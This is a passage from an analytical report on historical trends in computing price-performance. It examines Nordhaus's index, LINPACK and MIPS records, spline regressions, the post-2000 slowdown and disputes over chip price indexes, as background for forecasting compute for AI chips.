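The answer does not apply to the recent rates that forecasters usually prefer. Recent machines have better records, and a 20% error in one endpoint would change the ten-year slope in the example by only 8%. But when AI Impacts studied GPU prices in 2017, it found roughly fivefold disparities between versions of Geekbench, a widely used processor benchmark. An analyst who compared an old machine's score on one version with a new machine's score on another could get the ten-year slope wrong by 70%.

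### Independent checks

Nordhaus's index of computing speed joins several measures end to end, from addition times through Knight's ratings to modern benchmarks, so small biases at the joins could add up over a century. To test for this, he had a colleague, Ray Fair, time a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on simple arithmetic. It did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. Using these times in Moravec's formula, Nordhaus calculated that the machine was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a person calculating by hand. The chained index gave 4.1 × 10¹¹, a difference of only 15%.

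The match is less independent than it looks, because Moravec's formula also raises a machine's score for memory and for handling longer numbers. By Nordhaus's rough guide, a person takes seven seconds for an addition and 80 for a multiplication. With seven additions to each multiplication, the Dell was therefore about 4.6 × 10¹⁰ times as fast as a person. The index's ratio is about ten times higher, presumably mostly because of the credit for memory and longer numbers. Even with no allowance for those factors, the timing and the index differ by about one order of magnitude out of nearly twelve, so the test still rules out any large drift in speed, though it doesn't test prices.

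Nordhaus and Weese also compared benchmarks for personal computers, which are more relevant to the recent rate. WorldBench and SYSmark98 both timed machines on everyday office programs, while SPEC used more technical tasks. The growth figures for performance per inflation-adjusted dollar are logarithmic rates, so 24% and 38% correspond to ordinary annual growth of 27% and 46%.

| Measures compared | Period | Machines | Logarithmic growth per year | Tenfold time |
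|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldBench and SYSmark98 | December 1998 to November 1999 | the same 30 | 24% and 38% | 9.6 and 6.1 years |
| WorldBench and SPEC | 1995–1996 | the same 7 | 66% and 67% | 3.5 and 3.4 years |
| WorldBench and Nordhaus's index | 1992–2002 | 47 and 37, different machines | 52% and 62% | 4.4 and 3.7 years |

The comparison of 30 machines is the most surprising, because the two benchmarks gave very different rates of progress even though they almost agreed about which machines were faster (their scores had a correlation of 0.96). Eleven months is too short to measure a trend, and both rates have standard errors of about 20 percentage points. But much of that uncertainty comes from differences between machines, which affect both benchmarks alike, so it may not explain the gap between the rates. Nordhaus found discrepancies even when both benchmarks timed the same program,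 and the publishers could not tell him why.

The ten-year comparison is a better test of the recent rate because it changes both the performance measure and the machines. Its tenfold times of 3.7 and 4.4 years are on either side of the four years that Nordhaus's earlier draft gave for 1980 to 2001, which supports a figure of around four years. The choice of benchmark still matters a lot, because the difference between 3.7 and 4.4 years compounds to a factor of about 4.5 over 15 years.

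Studies by other economists agree less well. Nordhaus lists two on personal computers in the 1990s. Berndt and Rappaport found that real prices fell 38% a year, and Chwelos found 37%. At those rates, prices fall tenfold in about six years. Nordhaus's own figure for 1990 to 2002 is 57.5% a year, or tenfold in four years. Berndt and Rappaport used a hedonic method, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature of a computer. Chwelos priced a bundle that included memory, compatibility and networking as well as speed.

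Nordhaus's main explanation for slower price indexes of this kind is that computers increasingly do things other than compute, and the parts for those other tasks get cheaper more slowly. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor. But in his worked example, removing these parts raises the annual price decline between 1965 and 2005 only from 45% to 48%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in how the studies measure quality. The slower indexes therefore neither refute his rate for raw speed nor independently confirm it.

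The broadest check of speed ratings for older machines is Jones's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s*, on the Shape of Code. Jones collected four sets of performance estimates covering 1,306 systems, or 1,111 after removing duplicates. Three sets contain speeds calculated from a machine's characteristics: Knight's ratings, a 1980 list by Edward Lias, and estimates from a model by Ein-Dor and Feldmesser. The fourth contains results from running Whetstone, a test program, on each machine. Any two sets share about 20% of their systems, so Jones could compare ratings of the same machine. Each pair of measures had a straight-line relationship on logarithmic scales.

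The result makes it unlikely that Knight's ratings are wildly wrong, but a straight line doesn't mean that two measures give the same growth rate. If one measure rises only as the 0.9 power of the other, the points still form a straight line, but that measure takes 11% longer to grow tenfold. Jones does not report the slopes in his text, and he had no reliable way to put confidence limits on his combined ratings. The Whetstone results start only in the mid-1960s, so they cannot test Knight's ratings of machines that were obsolete by then. Like Nordhaus's timing experiment, the comparison covers speed, not price.

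### What independent confirmation would need

With r = 0.7, a fifth study based on the same lists would raise the effective number only from 1.29 to 1.32. A study of similar accuracy that shared no errors with the others would raise it to 2.29, if the analyst weighted it properly. That study would need new prices, new performance tests and a different selection of machines, because each of these is a source of shared error.

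Partial checks would take less work. AI Impacts suggested taking an existing dataset and comparing the entries from Moravec with those that later researchers added from other sources. McCallum also lists addition times, LINPACK speeds and several generations of SPEC scores beside his overall speed rating. Refitting the trend with one of these measures at a time would show how much it depends on his conversions, although the prices and machines would stay the same.

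New prices for early computers would have to come from records of what customers paid, such as contracts and invoices, rather than from Knight's rents again. New performance tests would run one fixed program on machines from different years, as Fair did on a single machine. Researchers would choose the machines by a rule, such as taking the best-selling models of each year, and would set that rule before they knew what growth rate it would produce. The years since 2000 would be the most valuable to cover, because a threefold error in that period can still change the answer.

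## Floating-point records before the 1990s

The long-run rate for MIPS is the least affected by errors in the data. But training an AI system consists almost entirely of floating-point arithmetic, and records of what that arithmetic cost before the 1990s are much sparser.

A floating-point number has two parts, a string of digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10²³. To add two of them, a machine has to line up the exponents, add the digits and then adjust the exponent of the result. Adding two whole numbers takes only the second step. A computer with floating-point circuits can do all three steps in one instruction, but a computer without them has to run a short program of ordinary instructions. Two machines with the same MIPS rating can therefore differ greatly in FLOP/s.

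In McCallum's table, the VAX 11/780, a popular minicomputer, ran at 1 MIPS and 0.14 million FLOP/s, or about seven instructions for each floating-point operation. The IBM PC/XT of 1983 needed roughly 25 instructions per operation, even with an optional floating-point chip. The Macintosh of 1984 had no such chip, and its floating-point score rounds to zero, which implies at least 100 instructions per operation. Many older business computers also lacked floating-point circuits, because payroll and stock control didn't need them.

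### LINPACK and its changing tests

LINPACK began as a library of Fortran programs for solving systems of linear equations. *TOP500 and Accidental Benchmarking* (Strohmaier, 2021) dates the first timings to 1977. They covered machines from the Cray-1 supercomputer to the DEC PDP-10. The 1979 users' guide included an appendix with results for 23 computers, so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take. *The LINPACK Benchmark* (Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet, 2002) calls the benchmark "in some sense, an accident". The collection of results grew "more as a hobby than anything else", and by 2002 it included more than 1,300 systems.

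The original test solves 100 equations in 100 unknowns. Solving n equations takes about 2n³/3 + 2n² additions and multiplications, or 687,000 for n = 100. The score is this number divided by the time taken. At 0.14 million FLOP/s, the VAX 11/780 would have needed about five seconds.

Because the test appeared so late, an older computer could get a score only if one was still running. The CDC 6600, a 1964 supercomputer, has a score, but none of the 1950s vacuum-tube machines in McCallum's table does.

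The scores also depend on software. A timeline on Netlib, an online library of mathematical software, gives the Cray-1 a speed of 4 million FLOP/s in 1979, 12 million in 1983 and 27 million in 1989. If these are results from the 100-equation test, the gain probably came from better compilers (the programs that translate Fortran into machine instructions), since the rules forbid any change to the test program. McCallum dates the machine to 1978 but uses the score of 12 million. The choice of score matters because the gap between the lowest and highest equals more than six years of progress at a rate of tenfold every 7.7 years.

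Dongarra later added two more tests. One uses 1,000 equations and lets manufacturers replace the solving program with their own. The other, for parallel computers, also lets them choose the problem size. Machines run closer to their peak speed on both tests. Dongarra and colleagues list eight processors that reached between 11% and 46% of their peak on the 100-equation test, so switching to a newer test partway through a series could raise the recorded speed up to about ninefold with no change in the hardware.

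### Counting the priced scores

Sandberg and Bostrom found that LINPACK speed per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years. AI Impacts trusted this figure because it believed they had hundreds of entries from before 1990, but the surviving online copy of McCallum's table has far fewer from that period.

| Period | Machines listed | With a LINPACK score | With a score and a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1983 | 128 | 5 | 3 |
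| 1983–1989 | 168 | 14 | 14 |
| 1990–2002 | 165 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 461 | 30 | 26 |

The three priced scores from before 1983 are for the CDC 6600, the IBM 370/158 and the Cray-1. "Hundreds" does fit the MIPS column, which has about 280 priced machines from before 1990, so AI Impacts may have assumed that the LINPACK estimate used those machines too.

Sandberg and Bostrom may have worked from a fuller version of the table. They compared MIPS with FLOP/s in five-year windows between 1970 and 2000, and repeated each fit several times, leaving out a different machine each time. The surviving copy has only two LINPACK scores for 1970 to 1982, too few for such fits in the early windows. But they also wrote that floating-point speed was "not as widely tested" as MIPS, and they warned of a small sample when they divided the machines by price. A fuller version could have had dozens of early scores,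 but probably not hundreds.

Refitting the surviving copy shows that we can conclude little from a handful of early machines. The table below uses prices in 2007 dollars and leaves out the Macintosh, whose score rounds to zero.

| Scores in the fit | Machines | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 25 | 4.4 years |
| 100-equation test only (1964–1990) | 18 | 13.5 years |
| 100-equation test, without the CDC 6600 | 17 | 8.8 years |

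The fit to all the tests gives a fast trend mainly because price-performance rises about 10,000-fold between the last 100-equation scores in 1990 and the first parallel score in 1996. Part of that jump comes from the change of test, and part from comparing DEC minicomputers with a supercomputer built from thousands of Intel processors. Fitting only the 100-equation scores avoids this problem, but leaving out a single machine then changes the estimate by almost five years.

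McCallum also appears to mix units, giving the parallel scores in billions of FLOP/s and the others in millions. An analyst who missed this would get 9.4 years from the same 25 machines. There is no evidence that Sandberg and Bostrom made this mistake. Neither the correct units nor the wrong ones reproduce their 7.7 years, which is another sign that they had different data.

The 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years comes from a bootstrap, which refits the trend to many random resamples of the same machines. The spread of the results shows how much the rate depends on which machines happen to be in the sample. It does not account for a change of test halfway through or for kinds of machine missing from the sample, so the true uncertainty is larger than this interval.

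### The Wikipedia estimate

The Wikipedia list's long-run tenfold time of 3.9 years means that prices fell by 14 orders of magnitude in 54 years. With a tenfold time of 7.7 years, they would have fallen by only seven. If both trends start from the same price in 1961, their present-day prices differ by a factor of ten million.

The Wikipedia record has only two entries before 1990, so its rate depends on which computer represents 1961. By McCallum's ratings, the IBM Stretch, a supercomputer of 1961, delivered about 45 times as many instructions per dollar as the small IBM 1620 of 1959. If the Wikipedia editors chose a computer for 1961 whose price per operation was too high by that factor, the tenfold time would lengthen only from 3.9 to 4.4 years, because the rate is measured over 54 years.

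The list's other problems are harder to quantify. AI Impacts found that the list seemed to mix peak and measured speeds, and could not tell why the editors had chosen those systems. If the early speeds are measured and the later ones are peak, the list exaggerates progress. For recent years, the list also follows the cheapest hardware, while McCallum's scores include many machines that were never good value for arithmetic. The cheapest hardware is more relevant to an AI developer, who will buy arithmetic wherever it costs least.

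### Converting MIPS to FLOP/s

Since MIPS ratings are so much more plentiful, it would be convenient to convert them, using Sandberg and Bostrom's finding that FLOP/s grow as MIPS to the power of 0.89. At a given price, MIPS rise tenfold in 5.6 years, so the tenfold time for FLOP/s is

5.6 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 6.3 years

This is shorter than the 7.7 years from the direct fit. Over 15 years, it implies 240 times as much computation per dollar, compared with 90 times for the direct fit. But the two estimates are close to compatible, because converting the MIPS confidence interval in the same way gives 6.0 to 6.6 years, which just overlaps the direct interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years. Sandberg and Bostrom also called an exponent of 0.8 "probably a safe assumption", which would give 7.0 years.

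The calculation assumes that buyers keep spending the same amount on each machine. With an exponent below 1, big machines deliver fewer FLOP/s for each MIPS than small ones. If the typical purchase fell from $1 million to $1,000, FLOP/s per dollar would rise by a further factor of about two, and the tenfold time would be slightly shorter than 6.3 years.

The exponent is not firmly established. The logarithms of MIPS and FLOP/s have a correlation of 0.79, so one explains about 62% of the variation in the other. Machines with the same MIPS rating can differ in FLOP/s by a factor of 100 or more. In the five-year windows, Sandberg and Bostrom found that the more reliable exponents were all close to 1, with a significant rise between 1986 and 1995. The exponent was slightly above 1 for cheaper computers. With an exponent of exactly 1, FLOP/s would have the same tenfold time as MIPS, 5.6 years.

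Some of the correlation may also be circular. For three machines in the surviving table (the CDC 6500, the CDC 7600 and the Cray-1), the MIPS rating is the LINPACK score divided by 0.14, the score of the VAX 11/780. For four large parallel computers, it is the LINPACK score in billions of FLOP/s multiplied by 789, which matches the ratio between the two ratings for a 12-processor DEC machine from 1997 that McCallum probably used as his reference. These seven of the 30 machines with both ratings therefore provide no evidence about how MIPS relate to FLOP/s. If Sandberg and Bostrom's version of the table had the same entries, they were partly comparing LINPACK with itself.

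MIPS is therefore a rough proxy for FLOP/s on ordinary processors between about 1970 and 2000. The exponent could differ for other hardware, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected it to rise above 1 if designers concentrated on high-performance arithmetic, for example in graphics cards. AI developers now do most of their computing on chips descended from those cards.

### Records that could fill the gap

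More speed records exist than McCallum's table includes. Dongarra's collection had more than 1,300 systems by 2002, while McCallum gives LINPACK scores for only 30. Many of the 280 or so machines that McCallum prices before 1990 are mainframes and minicomputers from well-known manufacturers, so a good number probably appear in Dongarra's reports. Matching the two lists by name would be the easiest way to improve the record for the 1980s.

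For the years before LINPACK, a researcher could use the 504 Whetstone results that Shape of Code compared with Knight's ratings. Whetstone imitates typical scientific and engineering work, so it is a reasonable test of floating-point speed. About 85% of the results are from the Fortran version of the program and only 5% are from the original Algol 60 version. Because the Fortran version gives higher scores, the analysis uses only the Fortran results. A researcher would also have to find prices for these machines by matching names.

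Knight is the best remaining source for the years before the mid-1960s. His separate scientific and commercial ratings could show whether scientific computing got cheaper at a different rate from commercial computing. But both ratings mix floating-point arithmetic with other work, and nobody can convert them into FLOP/s without the missing operation times.

Supercomputers have the opposite problem, because their floating-point speeds are well documented but their prices are not. The Top500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest computers by LINPACK score twice a year since 1993, but it does not give prices. According to Strohmaier, the fastest LINPACK score rose from 14 million FLOP/s in the late 1970s to 34 quadrillion 36 years later, growing tenfold every 3.8 years on average. That trend covers only speed, and buyers were also spending more. By McCallum's figures, Japan's Earth Simulator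 of 2002 was 15 times as fast as the American ASCI Red of 1996 but cost almost eight times as much, so speed per dollar only doubled.

Sandberg and Bostrom used a 3.7-year trend in supercomputer speed as a trend in price-performance, which would be right only if the price of a leading supercomputer stayed constant. They set the starting level from the approximate price of a single machine, the Roadrunner at Los Alamos.

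A few known prices are still enough for a rough check over a long period. At McCallum's price of $1 million and his score of 480,000 FLOP/s, the CDC 6600 of 1964 would have cost about $14 billion per billion FLOP/s in 2007 dollars. Sandberg and Bostrom give prices for three systems from around 2007, including Microwulf, a small home-built cluster, and a Sun mainframe for which they had only the base price. The table's last column assumes that easier tests made the newer machines' scores ten times too high. That factor is slightly larger than the largest gap Dongarra and colleagues found between the old test and peak speed.

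| Compared with the CDC 6600 of 1964 | Price per billion FLOP/s | Tenfold time | Tenfold time, allowing for easier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwulf (2007) | $48 | 5.1 years | 5.8 years |
| Roadrunner (2008) | about $97 | 5.4 years | 6.1 years |
| Sun M9000 (about 2007) | at least $496 | 5.8 years | 6.7 years |

All but one of these figures fall below the 6.5 to 9.2 year interval. If price-performance had risen tenfold only every 7.7 years since the CDC 6600, a billion FLOP/s would have cost about $36,000 in 2007, more than 70 times what it cost at the Sun's base price and 750 times what it cost with Microwulf. Errors in the early price would make little difference. If the CDC 6600 cost three times as much as McCallum lists, the Microwulf figure would fall only from 5.1 to 4.8 years.

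The comparison relies on four machines chosen without a fixed rule, and all the figures share one starting point. It cannot be used to tell whether progress was faster in some decades than in others. But as an average from the mid-1960s to 2007, a tenfold time of five to six and a half years fits known prices better than 3.9 or 7.7 years. This range also includes the 6.3 years from the MIPS conversion, which uses mostly different machines.

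## Testing whether the rate has stayed constant

A tenfold time that covers several decades is an average, and the rate can vary a lot around it without the variation being visible on a chart. If price-performance normally rises tenfold every 5 years, a decade at half that pace leaves the line one order of magnitude lower than it would have been. On a chart that spans about 14 orders of magnitude, the line still looks straight, but a forecaster who measured only that decade would get a tenfold time of 10 years.

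### Spline regression

An ordinary trend fit draws one straight line through the logarithms of the prices. A spline regression draws several lines, joined end to end at chosen dates called knots. The slope can change at each knot, but the fitted price cannot jump. Nordhaus fitted one to 235 machines in his 2007 article, with knots every ten years from 1945 to 1995:

ln(price) = a + b₀ × year + b₁ × (years since 1945) + b₂ × (years since 1955) + …

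Each "years since" term is zero before its date. Its coefficient is the change in slope at that date, so the slope in any period is the sum of the coefficients up to that point. Nordhaus's b₀ is −0.006, so prices fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.6% a year before 1945. Adding his b₁ of −0.445 gives a fall of 45.1% a year for 1945 to 1955, and adding his b₂ of +0.026 gives 42.5% a year for 1955 to 1965. Dividing 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10) by the rate gives the number of years prices take to fall tenfold.

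| Period | Logarithmic price decline per year | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 5.1 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 5.4 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 6.3 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 10.7 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 3.1 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 3.8 years |

The early rate of 0.6% has a standard error of 1.0 percentage points, so Nordhaus could not distinguish it from no progress. His test put the most likely date of the break at 1944, although neighbouring years fitted almost as well. He warned that his estimates for machines before 1945 could contain large errors, but no plausible error would hide a change this big.

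Of the later changes in the table, only the acceleration in 1985 is clearly larger than the noise, at more than six times its standard error. The slowdown in 1975 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and chance could easily have produced the changes in 1955, 1965 and 1995. A cautious reading is that price-performance improved at one moderate rate for the first 35 or 40 years and at a faster rate afterwards. Nordhaus splits the data at 1980 and finds that a tenfold improvement took 6.2 years before then and 3.6 years after.

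He could not explain the slow period or date it precisely. When he instead compared the median machine of each calendar decade, the slowdown began earlier and was milder. A tenfold change took 7.4 years between the 1960s and the 1970s and 8.0 years between the 1970s and the 1980s.

The spline may exaggerate the contrast between the decades before and after 1985. Because the lines must meet at each knot, a fitted price that is too high in 1985 makes the decline look too slow in the decade before and too fast in the decade after. If the 1985 price were three times too high, the corrected time for a tenfold fall would be 7.1 years before 1985 and 3.6 years after, instead of 10.7 and 3.1. Prices would still have fallen about twice as fast after 1985. A change in the mix of machines could have caused such an error. The median machine in Nordhaus's data had only half as much memory in the 1980s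 as in the 1970s, presumably because the list had begun to include small computers, which may have been worse value.

### Processors since 2000

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) continued Nordhaus's approach to 2022 for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. They took speeds from three generations of SPEC tests and linked them through machines that were tested in more than one generation. For example, one Cisco server scored 83 on the 2006 single-task integer test and 9.86 on the 2017 version, so they divided every 2017 score by 9.86 and multiplied it by 83. They matched the chips to prices from hardware websites, but only about one in 25 of their speed records had a price, which left 204 to 299 observations for each measure.

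SPEC reports integer and floating-point scores separately, each as a "speed" score, based on how quickly a machine finishes one task, and a "rate" score, based on how many tasks it completes in a given time. The rate score therefore gives more credit to chips with several cores. Coyle and Hampton put one knot at 2005, shortly after clock speeds stalled, and the other at 2015, mainly to space the knots evenly.

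Their results are easy to misread because they give the rates as percentages, but the figures are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100. Their average of 1.4 for 2015 to 2022 means that price-performance grew by about 3.3% a year. Their 19.5 for 2000 to 2005 is 45 in Nordhaus's units, which is about three-quarters of his 61 for the preceding period, not a third. Dividing 100 by one of their figures gives the number of years price-performance takes to grow tenfold at that rate.

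| SPEC measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | 3.9 years | 9.1 years | 20 years |
| Integer, speed | 9.1 years | 16 years | 42 years |
| Floating-point, rate | 3.8 years | 9.6 years | 24 years |
| Floating-point, speed | 6.5 years | 12 years | price rose 15% a year |
| Average rate of decline | 5.1 years | 11 years | about 70 years |

All four measures change more slowly after each knot, although the slowdowns for integer speed are not statistically significant. Coyle and Hampton suggest that floating-point speed may have become more expensive because AI and other heavy computing raised demand for it, and that the pandemic's supply problems may have raised the price further after 2020.

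The 70-year figure is very uncertain and sensitive to assumptions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 40 to about 310 years, and excluding the measure that became more expensive lowers the average to 26 years. Coyle and Hampton also assume a constant 10% interest rate when they convert prices into costs of use. A falling interest rate would lower the figure to 50 years.

Moving the knots changes the estimates even more. With knots at 2006, 2013 and 2017, the average tenfold time is 6.7 years before 2006 and 8.0 years from 2006 to 2013. The price then rises slightly until 2017, which could be chance, and the tenfold time from 2017 is 15.7 years. The same data can therefore give a "current" tenfold time of 16 years or 70, depending on where the knots are placed. Both are much longer than the 4 years that forecasters took from earlier studies.

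### Could faulty price data explain the slowdown?

Official statistics have long shown computing prices falling more slowly than performance tests do. In Nordhaus's comparison, the US government's price index for computers and peripherals fell at a rate of tenfold every 12 years between 1969 and 2004. His own index fell at a rate of tenfold every 4.5 years over almost the same period.

For microprocessors, the gap opened later. The official producer price index fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, in line with other estimates, but only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, attribute most of that slowdown to a change in how Intel, the dominant manufacturer, set its list prices. Within a year of launch, Intel cut the price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those it introduced between 2004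 and 2009, and only about 20% of those from 2010 to 2012.

This matters because the official index appears to use a matched-model method, which compares each chip's price with its price in the previous period. Suppose Intel launches a chip at $300 and keeps it at that price, then a year later launches one twice as fast for the same price. Buyers now pay half as much per unit of speed, but neither chip's price has changed, so the index stays flat.

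Byrne and colleagues built an alternative index from 177 desktop chips with SPEC scores. For each pair of adjacent years, they used a hedonic regression to estimate how price varied with performance and how much prices fell for a given performance. Their preferred version uses only list prices from a chip's first year on sale, because unannounced discounts on older models could make later list prices misleading. They also tried replacing the SPEC score with technical characteristics such as clock speed, number of cores and memory.

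| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index for microprocessors | 3.5 years | 7.6 years | 37 years |
| SPEC scores, first-year prices | 4.2 years | 3.7 years | 4.2 years |
| SPEC scores, all list prices | 4.5 years | 4.2 years | 7.3 years |
| Technical characteristics, first-year prices | 4.4 years | 12 years | 15 years |

The four indexes nearly agree for the first period, when Intel was still cutting its prices, but differ by a factor of nine for the last period. Byrne and colleagues conclude that constant-quality prices fell rapidly throughout.

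Flamm (2020), an economist at the University of Texas, disagrees in *Measuring Moore's Law*. He built an index using Intel's list prices from 1996 to 2014 and a long list of chip characteristics. He found that the rate of price decline slowed markedly after 2004, partly recovered from 2006 and slowed again from 2010. Retail prices from internet shops from 2001 to 2010 followed a similar pattern, so flat list prices alone could not explain his result. He concluded that the steady decline in the rival index was "most likely an artifact of omitted variables". He argues that a chip's features affect both its speed and what it costs to make, so a regression that includes only performance can attribute price differences caused by those features to the passage of time. In a simulation where the true price fall was $10, a regression on speed alone estimated it at $75.

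Byrne and colleagues have a reasonable reply to each point. Shop prices show what small buyers pay, while Intel may have given large customers private discounts. They cite a report that Intel's rebates to Dell totaled $4.3 billion between 2003 and 2007. They also found that the regression on technical characteristics implied no improvement in chip quality from 2010 to 2013, although SPEC scores were still rising. This quality estimate closely followed clock speed, which had stopped improving.

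A simpler calculation avoids the argument over which variables to include. According to Byrne and colleagues, the SPEC scores of new desktop chips rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, and their average launch price fell 11% a year over the longer period starting in 2000. Speed per dollar therefore grew by a factor of about 1.29 ÷ 0.89 = 1.45 a year, or tenfold every 6.2 years, before adjusting for inflation. From 2000 to 2004, scores rose 41% a year, and the same calculation gives tenfold growth every 5.0 years. On this evidence, growth in desktop chips' speed per dollar did slow after 2004, but far less than it does in the official index.

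The preferred hedonic index falls faster than this ratio because buyers paid disproportionately for speed. In the regressions for 2006 to 2013, a chip that was 10% faster sold for between 22% and 31% more, so the index counts a modest gain in speed as a large gain in quality. The plain ratio is better for forecasting how many operations a dollar will buy, though the index may be right for measuring what buyers value.

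List-price bias is a weaker objection to Coyle and Hampton's slowdown. They mostly used launch prices and compared newer chips with older ones, so whether Intel later cut an old chip's price makes little difference to their trend. Growing private discounts could still have exaggerated the slowdown, but price errors can't explain the part that appears in chip speeds. After 2015, the growth of SPEC scores fell by 40% to 50% on all four measures. Flamm also found that memory chips, which manufacturers sell in a highly competitive world market, fell in price at half their historical rate or less in the last five years of his data.

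The official price indexes in this debate cover different products. In *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, Hampton (2023) writes that CPU computing became between 10 and 1,000 times cheaper over two decades while the official index fell only threefold. That index covers "other semiconductor devices", including parts such as wafers and heat sinks. Between 2000 and 2005 it fell at a rate that would take 38 years to produce a tenfold drop, while the official microprocessor index was falling tenfold every three and a half years. Much of the gap that Hampton describes may therefore come from comparing different products. The Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing the microprocessor index in 2015, apparently for confidentiality reasons, so it is no longer available as an alternative.

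Even accurately measured prices can be a poor guide to the pace of technical progress. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's profit margins on microprocessors shrank during the 1990s, which made prices fall faster than manufacturing costs. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel also warn against treating a change in chip prices as a change in technical progress, even over moderately long periods. Some of the rapid price decline after 1985 may have come from shrinking margins, which can lower prices only until no margin is left.

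### How the choice of window changes the answer

Since the rate has varied, its average depends on the chosen start and end dates. The table below shows averages calculated from the two fitted splines, so differences within each series come only from the choice of dates.

| Series | Window | Average tenfold time |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1945–2006 | 4.9 years |
| Nordhaus | 1965–1985 | 8.0 years |
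| Nordhaus | 1980–2001 | 4.0 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, average | 2000–2005 | 5.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, average | 2000–2014 | 7.9 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, average | 2000–2022 | 11 years |

The average from 1980 to 2001 reproduces the four-year figure from Nordhaus's earlier draft, but the fitted rate was not steady over that period. It was 10.7 years for the first five years, 3.1 for the next ten and 3.8 for the last six. Starting in 1985 would have given an average of 3.3 years, and starting in 1975 would have given 4.5.

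Muehlhauser and Rieber's tenfold time of four years for 2000 to 2014 matches the earlier rate, but this is weak evidence that the rate persisted. Coyle and Hampton's data for the same 14 years give 7.9 years on average and 6.2 on the most favourable of their four measures, and the desktop chip figures suggest five to six years. Different machines and benchmarks could account for some of the difference, but the newer series have much better documentation, and all three estimates are slower than four years.

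The choice of time window can also create agreement with the long-run trend. Coyle and Hampton's figure of 5.1 years for 2000 to 2005 almost exactly matches Nordhaus's average since 1945. An analyst whose data ended in 2005 would have concluded that the rate had stayed constant for 60 years.

### Has growth been faster than exponential?

Some writers argue that the rate keeps increasing. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, bases this argument on a chart by Ray Kurzweil that starts in 1900. The post adds one recent machine, a 2023 AMD graphics card that performs 21.4 trillion FLOP/s and costs $270. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, which means that price-performance doubles in less and less time. On the fitted curve, the doubling time in 2023 is 0.93 years. At that rate, price-performance improves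 tenfold every 3.1 years. The post projects roughly a thousandfold improvement by 2030, compared with tenfold for an ordinary exponential trend.

The argument is worth testing carefully because it gives a reason to distrust recent data. On this view, each computing technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off until another replaces it. A study of one or two decades may cover only the last stage of a single technology, while a chart of the whole century includes the replacements.

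If growth had accelerated steadily, each period's rate would tend to be higher than the last. In Nordhaus's results, the rate drops from 45% to 22% over the first four periods after 1945, jumps to 74% and then drops again. Coyle and Hampton's rates keep falling after that. The upward curve since 1900 comes mostly from a single switch from nearly flat prices to rapid decline around 1944. A smooth accelerating curve will roughly fit any series that is flat for 45 years and steep for the next 60, even if the rate doesn't rise within either part.

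The post also claims that anyone who made ten-year forecasts with an exponential trend during the past century would have been "consistently wrong", always by predicting too little progress. Nordhaus's rates contradict this. A forecaster who assumed that each ten-year period after 1955 would repeat the previous period's rate would have predicted too much progress four times out of five, by factors of 1.3 to 4.3. The forecast would have been too low only for 1985 to 1995, when progress suddenly sped up, and it would have been too low by a factor of about 190.

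The timing of the replacements does not fit the theory well either. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes between 1956 and 1961, but the price decline did not speed up. Microprocessors arrived in 1971, shortly before the slowest period in the record. If a new technology needs time to mature, that would explain why the acceleration came only in 1985, but with a delay that long, the theory gives little help in predicting the next one.

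The post's projection relies on a curve fitted by eye. At a doubling time of 0.93 years, price-performance would rise about 185-fold in seven years, so a thousandfold gain would require the rate to increase by another third on average, or hardware that was below the curve in 2023 to catch up with it. The new data point also uses the price of a graphics card without the rest of the computer. In Nordhaus's example from 2005, the processor accounted for about a quarter of the price of a Dell computer, so switching from whole machines to components could add more than half an order of magnitude of apparent progress.

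A former chip designer who commented on the post checked the claim against Wikipedia's list of computing costs, whose figures show progress slowing since 1997. Price-performance on that list improved a hundredfold in the six years to 2003, another hundredfold in the next nine years, and another in the 11 years after that. On average, a tenfold improvement took 3, 4.5 and 5.5 years in those periods. The list is poorly documented, but it includes the same AMD card as the post.

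## Measuring the trend for AI chips

CPU price-performance has improved more slowly since 2000, but AI developers do most of their arithmetic on GPUs and similar chips designed for AI. Published estimates of how long price-performance takes to improve tenfold for those chips range from about 4 to 17 years, mostly because analysts chose to measure different things.

### What an analyst has to choose

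A list of every GPU on the market gives a long record, but most of its cards are for gaming and design work. A list of data-centre chips is closer to what AI developers buy, but it is short and lacks many prices. With either list, the analyst can track the best-value chip at each date, the average across chip models, or an average weighted by how much buyers spent on each model.

The price-performance of the best-value chip can move very differently from the average across all spending. In Epoch AI's data on AI chip sales, the best value at the end of 2025 was the TPU v6e, a chip that Google designs for its own use. It first appears in the data in the third quarter of 2024, and its price-performance barely changed over the next 15 months. In the same period, the average performance per dollar spent more than doubled, because buyers switched from Nvidia's H100 to its newer Blackwell generation.

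Launch prices are the easiest to collect, but they miss later discounts. The Radeon HD 5850 graphics card, for example, launched at $259 and sold for about $185 in March 2011. Street prices reflect discounts, but also temporary shortages, as in 2017, when cryptocurrency miners pushed GPU prices up. Data-centre chips usually have no public list price, because large customers negotiate. Some analysts price the chip alone, while others add a share of the server's cost.

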